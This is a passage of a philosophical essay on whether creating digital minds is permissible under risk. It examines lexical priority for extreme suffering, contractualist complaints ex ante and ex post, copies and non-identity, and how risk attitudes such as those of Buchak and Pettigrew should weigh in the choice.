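Tomasik suggests a natural place for a break between two intensities of suffering. If a suffering mind could press "Continue", for the sake of a later reward, or "Stop", the threshold would be the point at which it would press "Stop" whatever the reward. This also helps with another of Ord's objections, that a lexical view would forbid people to accept suffering for something they value more, because happiness could still make up for suffering that the sufferer would accept while experiencing it.

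Tomasik admits that the test has problems. Someone who receives nothing in return might press "Stop" at a pinprick. He also describes a variant by Elliot Olds, in which the sufferer may reset its brain to the moment before it agreed to the torture. It would then agree again, so a mind that preferred a reset to non-existence would implicitly endorse the bargain. (Tomasik expects that he would choose non-existence.)

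Developers could actually offer a digital mind this choice by restoring an earlier copy of it. But its training could distort its answer, as training could also distort a mind's decision about whether to switch itself off.

Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, argues that critics make lexical views look implausible by placing the threshold at an exact strength of stimulus, such as the temperature of a scorching object. A tiny rise in temperature might cause a large change in how an experience feels. This is a fair complaint about some versions of the objection, but it doesn't apply to Ord's, because his steps are differences in the intensity of the suffering itself.

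Vinding's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (2020) replies that a lexical view doesn't need a single decisive step. Suppose that three seconds of torment are worse than any amount of toe-stubbing, but one or two seconds are not. Enough toe-stubbing is then worse than one second of torment, enough one-second torments are worse than a two-second torment, and enough two-second torments are worse than a three-second one. Enough of each item in the series therefore outweighs the next, yet no amount of toe-stubbing outweighs three seconds of torment. The sequence argument fails because its second premise has to hold for any amount of torment, and on this view it doesn't hold for three seconds or more.

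That is plausible if the three seconds belong to one mind, since a pain can become unbearable as it goes on, but much less plausible if they belong to three minds. A third copy's torment could then make an infinite difference even though the first two copies' torment had not. We might have to investigate every mind that had ever existed to know whether a tormented copy was the third. Mogensen's assumption that lives count independently of one another rules out this dependence on other minds.

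Vinding also gives examples in which the build-up happens within a single mind, such as torture by three methods at once. But one could weaken the third method little by little until it disappeared. If each mind's suffering counts independently, the sequence argument applies to this series, with more minds at each step, so there is again a decisive step.

Knutsson uses many-valued logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The claim that enough of the milder suffering would be worse could then become gradually less true along the series, without suddenly becoming false at any point.

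Vinding describes other views on which the total value of happy lives levels off as their number grows, while the badness of miserable lives keeps growing. Enough miserable lives then outweigh any number of happy ones, and this requires no sharp break between similar intensities of suffering. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, objects to a similar treatment of headaches because it values different people's well-being differently. If a happy digital mind were copied a trillion times, the last copy would add almost no value, even though its life was as good as the first copy's.

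### When a one-in-a-billion difference decides

A defender who could answer the sequence argument would still need a rule for choosing under risk. Smith discusses one called *lexicographic expected utility*, which gives each act more than one score. For digital minds, one score would be the expected amount of extreme suffering, and another the expected value of everything else. The chooser considers everything else only if the acts tie on extreme suffering.

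Separate scores work better than treating extreme suffering as infinitely bad. In Smith's example, a doctor can choose among three drugs that would cure a fatal disease but might kill the patient. The chances of death are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If death is infinitely bad, any chance of it is also infinitely bad, so all three drugs are equally bad. With separate scores, the doctor chooses the safest drug.

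But the rule lets tiny differences decide everything. Suppose the same number of minds would suffer in the bad outcome whatever people choose, so that only its probability differs:

| | Chance of extreme suffering | Expected value of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Create | 5.0000001% | +1,000,000 |
| Abstain | 5% | 0 |

If creating digital minds adds one in a billion to the chance of extreme suffering, the lexical rule favours abstaining, even if the other benefits were a trillion times larger. Two real options almost never carry exactly the same risk of extreme suffering, so the happiness of digital minds would practically never affect the decision.

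Like maximin, a rule that tolerates no risk is absurdly demanding in ordinary life, as Huemer argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010). In Smith's example, if avoiding deaths has lexical priority over relieving headaches, the tiny chance of a fatal accident rules out driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend.

In *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, Vinding (2022) replies that lexical views lead to less peculiar priorities in practice, because we rarely know who is suffering extremely. He compares helping a billion small beings, each of a type that has a 10% chance of being capable of such suffering, with helping a million larger ones, for which the chance is 51%. In expectation, the first group contains 100 million beings capable of extreme suffering and the second only 510,000, so the first takes priority, all else equal. A little more or less evidence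 about either group changes the priorities only gradually.

This makes the rule more sensible for choosing whom to help but doesn't give happiness any more influence. Vinding also notes that other evils, such as premature death or violations of rights, might have equally high priority. That could justify some ordinary risks, but it wouldn't strengthen the case for creating happy minds unless those minds could prevent such evils.

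Huemer also considers applying lexical priority only when the bad result is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the priority would almost never apply. Nobody can be certain that digital minds would suffer, so this approach would permit creating them whenever the upside was large enough.

### When the rule requires creating digital minds

A lexical rule sometimes requires people to create digital minds. It does so if the overall chance of extreme suffering is 5% without digital minds and 4% with them, and the amount of suffering at stake is the same. The chance could fall in this way if digital minds helped to prevent extreme animal suffering, or if a careful developer's minds replaced those of a careless rival.

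The rule would still require this if the new minds lived dull lives, or even if trillions of them were mildly miserable, because mild misery matters only as a tie-breaker.

What the rule requires can depend on whether it minimises the chance of extreme suffering or the expected amount. Suppose that not creating digital minds leaves a 5% chance that a trillion minds will suffer extremely, while creating them leaves a 4% chance that ten trillion will. Creating them lowers the chance but raises the expected number of sufferers from 50 billion to 400 billion. A rule that minimises the chance therefore requires creating them, while one that minimises the expected number requires abstaining.

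The expected number of victims seems a better measure than the probability that any extreme suffering occurs. Some person or animal will almost certainly suffer extremely whatever anyone decides about digital minds, so a rule based only on that probability would rank a future with one more victim and a future with a trillion more almost equally.

### Ignoring small chances

As with maximin, one could ignore tiny risks to keep them from dominating the decision. Suppose lexical priority applies only when an act has more than a 1% chance of causing extreme suffering. Two independent projects to create digital minds each have a 0.8% chance. Each is permissible if its benefits are large enough, whether or not the other goes ahead. But together they have about a 1.6% chance of causing extreme suffering, so carrying out both is forbidden. Huemer thinks that if each of two acts is permissible whether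 or not one does the other, it should be permissible to do both. He credits Frank Jackson and Michael Smith with an earlier version of this argument.

A defender could apply the threshold to the whole series of projects, so that the first uses up most of the allowance and the second is no longer permissible. Huemer replies with the example of criminal trials. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is less than a thousandth of the threshold, over millions of trials they will almost certainly punish someone innocent, so the rule would prohibit nearly any system of criminal justice. Similarly, about a thousand digital-minds projects with a one-in-100,000 chance each would use up the entire 1% allowance.

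It is also unclear whose projects belong in the series. If it includes every developer's projects, a careful developer might have to stop because careless ones have already taken too much risk. If it includes only the developer's own projects, the developer might gain a new risk allowance by founding another company. Huemer finds the same difficulty with juries, where the standard of proof could depend on which other trials the jurors had served on.

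The rule could instead limit the risk to each individual rather than the total risk. Huemer shows that with a limit of 10%, a soldier could not take a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person. But he could destroy one of ten cities of a million people each, provided a computer picked the city at random, since each inhabitant's chance of dying would be exactly 10%. A developer could likewise put a tenth of its digital minds through agony if it chose them by lottery.

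Smith prefers to define negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is, partly because ignoring improbable outcomes can destabilise the whole theory. This may work for familiar activities such as driving, but it is harder to apply to digital minds because nobody knows what a normal life would be for one.

### Rounding the expected harm

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes a different repair, meant to give AI systems absolute prohibitions, such as one on killing, without paralysing them over tiny risks. One aim is to stop an AI from replacing humanity with a larger population of happier beings. He doesn't discuss whether people should create digital minds, but his method can be applied to that choice.

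Barrington rounds the *expected* violation of a duty to the nearest multiple of some number, without discounting small probabilities. If two acts tie after rounding, the chooser picks the one with the higher expected value. Suppose the duty is not to cause extreme suffering, and the chooser rounds the expected number of sufferers to the nearest thousand. A one-in-a-billion chance that one mind will suffer rounds to zero, but the same chance that a trillion minds will suffer counts as a thousand sufferers. A rule that ignores probabilities below 1% would ignore both risks.

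Rounding also helps when no option is safe. If abstaining would lead to 10,200 expected sufferers and creating digital minds to 10,300, both round to 10,000, so the choice can depend on other benefits. Barrington objects that people who merely ignored small probabilities would have to take the smaller of two substantial risks, no matter what benefits they gave up.

But the rounding unit is difficult to choose. If a trillion minds would suffer in the earlier table, creating them raises the expected number of sufferers from 50 billion to 50 billion and one thousand. Rounding to the nearest thousand preserves that difference, so a one-in-a-billion chance still determines the choice. Rounding to the nearest million removes the difference, but treats a project with 499,999 expected sufferers as if it had none. Barrington says only that the unit depends on the context.

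The risks of separate projects can also add up under rounding, as they did under a threshold. If we round to the nearest thousand, 400 expected sufferers from one project round to zero, but 800 from two such projects round to a thousand. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once someone has already taken risks, but this again raises Huemer's question of whose risks count.

Barrington accepts that his rule violates the sure-thing principle, and gives an example. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its hundred chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger would kill her but save many other people. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger would only frighten her. If Ronnie knew whether the first chamber was loaded, he ought not to pull the trigger either way. But if he doesn't know, the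 1% chance of killing her can round to zero, and the lives he might save then count in favour of pulling it.

Barrington argues that this doesn't make such agents irrational in a harmful way. For digital minds, though, it could give developers a bad incentive to avoid learning how the minds would fare. In a case with the same structure, a developer would be allowed to create minds only while ignorant of this, because either result of a perfect test would oblige it to stop.

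### Very large but finite weights

Huemer thinks giving up infinite priority is simpler. If a harm that is certain to occur provides a reason of finite weight, a 1% chance of that harm provides a reason a hundredth as strong, so no threshold or rounding is needed. Vinding describes a similarly finite view that is lexical only in practice. On this view, the badness of suffering rises so steeply with its intensity that no amount of mild suffering that could physically exist would be worse than one case of the most extreme kind. Because the ratio is finite, the sequence argument does not undermine the view.

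Someone could treat happiness in the same way. Suppose one tortured life outweighs up to a trillion happy ones. A one-in-a-billion chance of one tortured life then outweighs only up to a thousand happy lives, so a tiny risk of torture no longer outweighs any amount of happiness. But the standard for creating digital minds is still extremely strict. If every mind would be either happy or tortured, creating them is better than creating none only if each has less than about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being tortured, however many are created.

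By contrast, a limit on the value of happiness makes the case for abstaining stronger with more copies, because the possible harm keeps rising after the possible benefit has nearly stopped. Suppose no amount of happiness can outweigh more than a thousand tortured lives, and a million happy lives already come close to this limit. If a million copies of one program would either all flourish or all suffer torture, creating them has higher expected value than abstaining only when the chance of torture is below about one in a thousand. For a trillion copies, the chance must be below about one in a billion. Under risk-weighted expected utility, however, multiplying both outcomes by the same number left the verdict unchanged.

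## What the worst-off digital mind could claim

When people add up the value of a population, the happiness of some minds can offset the misery of others. A miserable mind could object that the others' happiness does nothing for it. *Contractualism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, starts from objections of this kind. Rüger explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) that, on this theory, an act is right only if it is justifiable to every individual, meaning that it is permitted by a principle nobody could reasonably reject for personal reasons.

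Contractualists compare complaints one at a time and don't add them up. Suppose we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare other people a mild headache. No single headache gives anyone a complaint as strong as Ann's, so we should save her, however many people would have headaches. In general, we should choose the act whose strongest individual complaint is weakest. This is closer to minimax regret than to maximin, because someone who would be equally badly off whatever we did has no complaint.

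### Judging a risk before or after

An *ex ante* complaint depends on a person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while an *ex post* complaint depends on how the person's life turns out. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante version. In Frick's main example, as Rüger reports it, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of recovering completely and a 0.1% chance of dying.

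Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The riskier vaccine then gives each child an expected value of 9.99, so someone who cared only about Ann would choose it for her, and the same is true of every other child. Frick concludes that we should use it, because we could truthfully tell every child, including those who die, that we did what was best for them given what we knew. Ex post contractualism instead favours the safer vaccine, because the thousand or so children who would die under the riskier one have much stronger complaints than a child with a paralysed leg.

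*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a problem with each version. Allowing ex post complaints makes it hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates, but if contractualism allows only ex ante complaints, it is unclear how it differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### A million minds with the same odds

These philosophers wrote about humans, but their theories can be extended to digital minds. Suppose developers plan to create a million minds, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of misery and otherwise certain to flourish. Flourishing is worth +1 to a mind and misery −5,000, so each mind's life has an expected value of about +0.5.

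If the risks are independent, perhaps because each mind has its own training and hardware, about 100 minds will be miserable, and the chance that none will be is less than 1 in 10⁴³. If the minds are copies that will either all flourish or all be miserable, the chance that all million are miserable is 1 in 10,000. Each mind has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being miserable under both plans.

| | Independent risks | One shared fate |
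|---|---|---|
| Number of miserable minds | about 100, almost certainly | 0 or 1,000,000 |
| Strongest ex ante complaint | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strongest ex post complaint, discounted by the chance that anyone has it | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Expected total value | +500,000 | +500,000 |
| Risk-weighted total, near Buchak's limit | +460,000 | −290,000 |

Each mind's ex ante complaint is the harm of misery multiplied by that mind's chance of suffering it. The chance of flourishing outweighs this complaint, so an ex ante contractualist could accept both plans.

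The discount in the ex post row follows Rüger's suggestion that ex post contractualists should consider how likely the harmful outcomes are. He finds a similar view in Otsuka (2015), *Risking life and limb*. On a simple version, a complaint keeps its full strength if somebody is sure to have it, even if nobody knows who, and weakens as the chance that anybody will have it falls. This makes the complaint against the plan with independent risks ten thousand times stronger than the complaint against the shared fate.

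Risk aversion about totals has the opposite effect. If the risks are independent, the total is fairly predictable, so a chooser near Buchak's limit would create the minds. The same chooser would not create them if they all shared one fate, but would accept both plans if misery were only as bad as flourishing is good. Maximin over totals would reject both plans, since all million independent minds could conceivably be unlucky. Developers who gave every mind a different design would therefore make a catastrophe less likely, but some minds would almost certainly suffer.

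Contractualism seems too lenient when the minds share one fate. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million miserable minds produces a complaint no stronger than the same chance of one. The philosopher Tomi Francis argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people, even if this means not saving a few people from certainly suffering the same harm. He says that the most popular versions of both the ex ante and ex post views imply otherwise. Suppose the developers could either repair ten minds otherwise certain to be miserable or remove the shared risk to the million. Under both views, they should repair the ten, although removing the risk would spare 100 minds on average.

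In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. Under this proposal, each copy could object to having lived under a risk of misery, even if all the copies flourished. But as long as contractualists compare these objections one by one, a million minds at risk still count for little more than one.

### Knowing that someone will suffer

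Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012) that good prospects for everyone don't always justify an act. They imagine Teresa, who can give two children one of two medicines to stop them going blind. The first leaves both with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 to each. The second gives one child perfect sight, worth 1, and leaves the other severely impaired, at 0.65, with each child equally likely to get either outcome. Each child's expected value is higher with the second medicine, at 0.825 compared with 0.8.

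But Teresa gives extra weight to the worse-off child. If she knew which child would do badly with the second medicine, she would choose the first for that child's sake, whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine now. Their argument relies on a version of the sure-thing principle: if you would choose the same option in every possible state, you should choose it before you know which state you are in.

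Suppose the million copies will each run in a separate server slot. Inspectors find that 100 of the slots have a fault that makes any mind in them miserable, but then lose the record of which ones. Each copy now has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misery. But someone who would refuse to launch if they knew which 100 copies would be miserable would refuse whatever the record showed, so they should also refuse without it.

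The principle doesn't strictly apply to independent risks, because there is a tiny chance that there will be no victims. It doesn't apply to the shared fate either, since someone with full information would launch in one state and not in the other. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve exclude cases where everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. Their argument also doesn't show that 100 victims are too many. They give extra weight to the worse off but not absolute priority, so someone could know who the victims would be and still launch for the sake of the other 999,900.

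Rüger's objection to the ex ante version also concerns missing information. A villain has put 26 hostages in individual glass boxes, 25 of them made of thick glass. He will either shoot at the thin box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the thick ones, leaving 25 people slightly but permanently disfigured, at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the thin box, contractualists agree that you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, shooting at the thin box gives each hostage an expected value of about 9.62, against 9.52 for the alternative. Ex ante contractualists must then let the person in the thin box die, and Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change the verdict.

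Similarly, ex ante contractualism could permit the launch while the inspectors' record is missing and forbid it once somebody finds the record. Frick accepts something close to this, since he thinks we may go ahead if identifying the victims would cost more than we could reasonably be expected to spend. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve add that Teresa should get the missing information if she easily can. Developers would have a further reason to look for the record, because they could then leave the faulty slots empty.

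### Whether a mind has prospects before it exists

The children with the virus already exist, but the digital minds don't. Mogensen argues that a person has no level of welfare in an outcome where they don't exist, so their prospects under a gamble are undefined unless they exist in every possible outcome.

If the same million minds would exist whether they flourished or suffered, creating them gives each one a well-defined prospect. The difficulty is comparing that prospect with not creating them, which gives them no prospect at all.

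The ex ante defence works only if the same mind could have turned out either miserable or flourishing. It fails if chance determines which minds exist. Suppose training starts from a random number that shapes a mind so deeply that a different number would have produced a different mind. One number in 10,000 produces a miserable mind, and the rest produce flourishing ones. No mind then ever had a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of flourishing. The miserable minds are miserable in every outcome in which they exist, so the developers can't tell them that the gamble was in their interest.

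Giving non-existence a welfare of zero would restore the comparison with abstaining. Mogensen finds this unbelievable, and borrows the philosopher John Broome's analogy that non-existence has no welfare level, just as logic has no temperature. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or equality for possible people?*, propose instead to combine how well a person's life actually goes with how well it could be expected to go given that the person exists. They apply this to choices that affect who will exist but not how many, so it could help compare two designs for a million minds, but not decide whether to create a million or none.

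### Complaints about lost bliss

Contractualism fits well with the asymmetry that Elmore defends, because a miserable mind can complain about being created, but nobody exists to complain about not being created. Mogensen doubts that we can owe anything to someone who never exists. On his account, any reason to bring about a happier population of different people has to be impersonal, so it falls outside contractualism, which covers only what we owe to individuals.

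Frick's *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020) tries to explain the asymmetry by arguing that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* tries to explain how a miserable life could be worse for someone than not existing, even though a happy life is not better.

A strict form of this asymmetry would also defeat the ex ante defence of creating digital minds. If a happy life is no better for a mind than never existing, a chance of flourishing can't make up for a chance of misery. Each mind then has a complaint of 0.5 that nothing offsets, and both plans are wrong unless somebody has a stronger complaint against abstaining. The same reasoning would count against having human children, since any child might be miserable. Nebel responds to a similar worry about his own view.

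On a less strict view, a good chance of happiness can make a risk acceptable for the mind that bears it, but doesn't give anyone a reason to create that mind. Under the ex ante version, creating digital minds would then be permissible but never required for their sake, however happy they might be.

People who already exist could also complain. Suppose abstaining would deprive one human of a benefit worth 1. On the ex ante version, that complaint is stronger than the minds' complaint of 0.5, even if their happiness counts for nothing, so the developers should go ahead with either plan. On the discounted ex post version, the complaint of 5,000 would still rule out the plan with independent risks. But the plan with a shared fate would be acceptable, so one person's modest benefit could justify a 1 in 10,000 chance of creating a million miserable minds.

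### Who complains when the minds are copies

The calculations so far count a million copies as a million individuals. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the person it came from. This matters to contractualists because they refuse to add up benefits and harms across people but can do so within one person's life, as when somebody accepts a painful operation to be healthier later.

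If all the copies are one person, the plan with independent risks gives that person 999,900 good strands of life and 100 terrible ones. The overall value is about +500,000. Since the 100 miserable copies also no longer have separate complaints, even an ex post contractualist could accept the plan. The plan with a shared fate looks much worse than before, because one person might now suffer a million lives' worth of misery. The discounted complaint rises from 0.5 to 500,000, although the likely flourishing rises by the same factor.

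Treating the copies as one person is hard to defend once they have different experiences. Rüger quotes the writer C. S. Lewis, who observed that when two people have equally bad toothaches, nobody feels a pain twice as bad. The same seems true of two copies. A miserable copy doesn't feel the joy of the others, whether or not we call them all one person. The one-person view is more plausible for copies that have exactly the same experiences. It would help the developers most when some copies flourish while others are miserable, but it is least plausible then because the copies' experiences have already diverged.

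Even if every copy is a separate individual, its prospects may depend on how we refer to it. *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017) raises this problem for people in general. In the server example, copy number 4,071 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misery, but "the copy in the first faulty slot" is certain to be miserable, and these could be the same mind. Likewise, "the person in Rüger's thin glass box" is certain to die under that description. We can identify humans by their names and histories, but identical copies that haven't started running have little more than a serial number and a slot, both of which the developer assigns.

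A related paper, *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, favours a supervaluationist reading. Roughly, an act is in everyone's interest only if this is true under every acceptable way of referring to them. If "the copy in the first faulty slot" is acceptable, launching is not in every copy's interest, and the ex ante defence fails. If only serial numbers are acceptable, the defence holds, but it needs an explanation of why a serial number is a better guide to a mind's interests than the hardware it runs on.

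### Safeguards

A miserable mind might complain that the developers should never have created it, or that they should have protected it better. The complaint about protection makes sense only if the protected mind would have been the same mind. The philosopher Corey Katz discusses the case of Wilma, who could lower the risk of having a blind child by taking pills for two months before conceiving. She doesn't bother to wait, and has a blind daughter, Pebbles. If Wilma had waited, she would have had a different child, so it is hard to say that she wronged Pebbles. Katz argues that contractualism alone cannot solve this puzzle, known as the *non-identity problem*.

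Safeguards that change a system's architecture or training might replace one mind with another. If so, a mildly frustrated mind whose life was still worth living couldn't complain that the developers had skipped the safeguards, because it wouldn't have existed with them. But a mind could still object to being created if its life was worse than nothing.

Safeguards for minds that are already running avoid this puzzle. If developers monitored every mind for distress and moved any sufferer to a working slot, the same mind would survive the repair. Suppose each mind would live for 10,000 days, and developers could detect and end any misery within a day. One day of misery would count for −0.5, and the rest of the life would be worth almost +1, for a total of about +0.5. Even the unluckiest mind would then have a life worth living. Its complaint would no longer be a reason against creating it,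 unless a day of such misery is so bad that no later happiness could make up for it.

Developers may have to choose between repairing existing minds and preventing failures in future ones. Rüger describes another of Frick's cases, in which we can either rescue a trapped miner or use the money to cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 future miners from 3% to 1%. Prevention would save two lives on average, but no future miner has a claim as strong as the trapped miner's, so ex ante contractualism favours the rescue. By the same reasoning, a developer should repair one miserable mind rather than halve an independent 1-in-10,000 risk to each of a million future minds, even though that would spare about 50 of them.

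Frick admits that this goes too far when the numbers are large enough. With 1,000 future miners, and so 20 expected deaths, he would also consider the overall loss of life. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could also appeal to considerations outside their theory, and that a theory isn't worth much if its defenders do this whenever it gives the wrong answer. An ex post contractualist wouldn't need to do this for the digital minds, because preventing the failures would almost certainly spare dozens of them from misery. Each would have a complaint as strong as that of the mind awaiting repair, and Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally strong complaints.

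### Compensation

Developers might also compensate the minds that suffer. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If the developers justified the risk to each mind in advance, bad luck doesn't seem to give a mind any new complaint. Ex post contractualism can explain compensation more easily, because compensation improves the victim's life and so weakens their complaint.

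Some complaints call only for better treatment. Shulman and Bostrom expect commercial pressure to make developers delete obsolete minds frequently and run newer ones on the same hardware. They suggest that a mind that could have lived long but faces early deletion might have an especially strong claim to life-extending resources or other compensation. If its short life was happy, it has no reason to wish the developers had never created it. For a mind in constant misery, though, extra running time would only make things worse.

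Compensation is also much easier to arrange when the risks are independent. Suppose well-being could be transferred without loss, for instance by giving recovered victims more computing time. Raising 100 victims from −5,000 to +0.5 would take about 500,000 units, or half a unit from each flourishing mind, leaving every mind at about +0.5. If all the copies shared one fate and it went badly, no flourishing copies could contribute, and humans would have to find about five billion units. They might not even realise they owed anything, because there would be no healthy copy whose behaviour they could compare with the others'.

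## Whose attitude to risk should decide

Whether a life with a 1 in 10,000 chance of misery is a good prospect can depend on how the mind facing it feels about risk. In the earlier example of a million minds, each life had an expected value of about +0.5. For a mind as cautious as Buchak's limit allows, the same prospect is worth about −0.3.

The people deciding whether to create the minds disagree in the same way. With equal stakes, the required chance of flourishing ranged from 50% under expected value to 76% near Buchak's limit. If the actual chance is 70% and both attitudes are reasonable, whether to create them depends on whose attitude the chooser should use.

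The person making the choice could use their own attitude to risk. Pettigrew assumes this in one version of his argument about extinction, which implies that a cautious donor and a bold donor should give to different charities. But neither the donor nor the developer of digital minds bears most of the risk.

### Caution as the default

Buchak's *Risk Principle* covers choices on behalf of another person. If we know that person's attitude to risk, we should use it. If we don't, we should assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. She first used the principle in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, to argue that the interests of worse-off people matter more than those of better-off people. (Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, disputes the assumptions of that argument.)

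The idea is to make a choice that nobody could fault us for. Suppose you drive a carpool and find that the back seatbelts are broken. You need your passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late, even if everyone would prefer to take the risk. Buchak contrasts this with buying ice cream for a friend whose tastes you don't know. No flavour is the default, so the slightest evidence of what your friend likes is enough to choose one.

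She admits that she can't explain why someone who ends up badly off can complain that we took too much risk, while someone who ends up well off apparently can't complain that we took too little. The carpool example makes this asymmetry seem more natural than it is, because repairing the seatbelts takes only a few minutes. Not creating digital minds could prevent trillions of happy lives, though the minds that would have lived them wouldn't exist to complain.

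Buchak extends the principle to future people in her argument about climate policy. We don't know their attitudes to risk, so we must assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. We can't treat present people as a representative sample, because future people are too distant for us to know that they resemble us, and they never authorised us to decide for them. They also bear the worst consequences and are at least as numerous as present people, so their preferences must count for at least as much as ours. She concludes that we should be very cautious when the largest effects of a decision fall on a large group of future individuals.

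Buchak doesn't apply this principle to digital minds, but they would also be future individuals, and human psychology is even weaker evidence of their attitudes to risk. If the principle covers them, the 76% threshold applies. Buchak (2026) has since argued that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people.

### Pettigrew's hikers

Pettigrew agrees that cautious people should count for more, and gives an example. Eight hikers are roped together on a snowy mountain. Their leader must decide whether to climb a dangerous section, where a fall would pull everyone down and injure them badly, or lead the group back. She can't consult the others in time. She knows that they all agree on the odds, on how good reaching the summit would be and on how bad the injuries would be, but that three of the eight are cautious enough to want to descend.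 Pettigrew thinks she should lead the group back, even though most of them would go on.

However, he finds Buchak's principle too strict. It would forbid taking a risk on an acquaintance's behalf even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it. A government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens are too risk-averse to accept them. And if you choose a holiday for yourself and a cautious friend, you may pick the city that will be either good or wonderful over the one that is sure to be very good, because neither choice could harm anyone.

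Pettigrew's revised principle therefore applies only to choices that might harm the people affected. It averages their risk functions:

r = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λₙrₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the risk functions of the n people, and the weights λ₁ to λₙ add up to 1. More cautious people get larger weights. If the chooser doesn't know who will exist, they average the risk functions within each possible population and then average the results across populations, taking into account how likely each population is and again giving more weight to the more cautious results.

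Pettigrew doesn't fix the weights, and they can decide the outcome. Suppose the summit would be as much better than descending as the injuries would be worse, and the chance of reaching it is 65%. Suppose also that three hikers are near Buchak's limit and the other five are neutral about risk. The climb is worthwhile if the averaged function exceeds 0.5 at that probability. It is about 0.53 if every hiker counts equally, so the leader should climb, but about 0.47 if each cautious hiker counts twice, in which case she should descend.

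He expects future populations to be risk-averse because most people today are. This is a reasonable guess about our descendants but a poor one about digital minds, because their designers might not make them risk-averse.

### Whether the cautious deserve extra weight

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see no principled reason to give complaints about too much risk more weight than complaints about too little. We could instead average all reasonable attitudes equally, or rank one act above another only if every reasonable attitude agrees. With equal stakes and a 70% chance of flourishing, the rule requiring agreement would rank neither creating digital minds nor abstaining above the other.

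They also question why we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk at all. On Buchak's theory, a person's attitude to risk is their judgement about how to pursue their goals under uncertainty. If that judgement doesn't determine what is in the person's interest, someone trying to promote their interests has little reason to follow it, except perhaps as their legal proxy or elected representative.

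Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the hiking case differently, by a duty not to impose significant risks of harm on people who haven't consented. On their view, the leader should descend because the others haven't agreed to risk serious injury. Suppose a patient agrees to a risky operation that is beneficial in expectation, and the surgeon doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. Operating seems permissible, but Pettigrew's principle appears to forbid it, since the patient may well be risk-averse.

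A duty about consent explains the case more directly than the reply Pettigrew could give, that agreeing to the operation is itself evidence of the patient's attitude to risk. The duty also explains why you may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, a result Pettigrew gets only by restricting his view to harmful choices. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that the duty fits these intuitions better than giving extra weight to the cautious does, not that it exists.

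No digital mind can consent to its own creation. If the duty covers creating someone, it forbids any project with a significant risk of misery, however large the possible benefits and whatever the minds' attitudes to risk. But a human child cannot consent to being created either, so the duty would also forbid having a child who faced a comparable risk.

### The timid child and the bold child

A choice that determines who will exist can also determine their attitudes to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who could have a child in their turbulent twenties or a different child in their stable thirties. The earlier child would be equally likely to have a very happy life or a very unhappy one, and would grow up timid about risk. The later child would certainly have a satisfied life, but would grow up bold.

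They give no figures, so suppose the very happy life is worth +100, the very unhappy one −100 and the satisfied one +20. The timid child's risk function is r(x) = x², and the bold child's is r(x) = √x, which gives good outcomes extra weight.

| | Possible outcomes | Value by the timid child's attitude | Value by the bold child's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the timid child earlier | +100 or −100 | −50 | +41 |
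| Have the bold child later | +20 for certain | +20 | +20 |

If the parent has the timid child, that child's attitude to risk favours having waited, but if the parent waits, the bold child's attitude favours not having waited. Either way, the parent should have done the other thing. It also seems absurd that having a child who is certain to be satisfied could be wrong simply because that child likes risk.

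The philosopher Krister Bykvist suggested that, in similar puzzles about changing preferences, we judge each life only by the desires we would have if we led it. If we likewise judge each option by the attitude of the child it would produce, having the timid child is worth −50 and having the bold child is worth +20, so the parent should wait.

But this solution fails in another case. Suppose the parent will have a child who faces the even gamble wherever they live. Growing up in a quiet suburb would make the child timid, while a hectic city would make the child bold. The suburb is slightly more pleasant, so its outcomes are +101 and −99 instead of +100 and −100. Judged by the attitude each place produces, the suburb is worth −49 and the city +41. This solution therefore implies that the parent should choose the city, even though the child would be worse off there whether the gamble went well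 or badly.

This also breaks a requirement of risk-weighted expected utility (REU), that a chooser evaluate all the options with the same attitude to risk.

### Adding up prospects or risk-weighting the total

Mogensen argues that if we defer to people's attitudes to risk because we shouldn't impose risks they wouldn't take for themselves, we should evaluate each person's prospects by that person's own attitude and then combine the results, for instance by adding them up. Pettigrew instead adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then applies a collective risk function to the totals.

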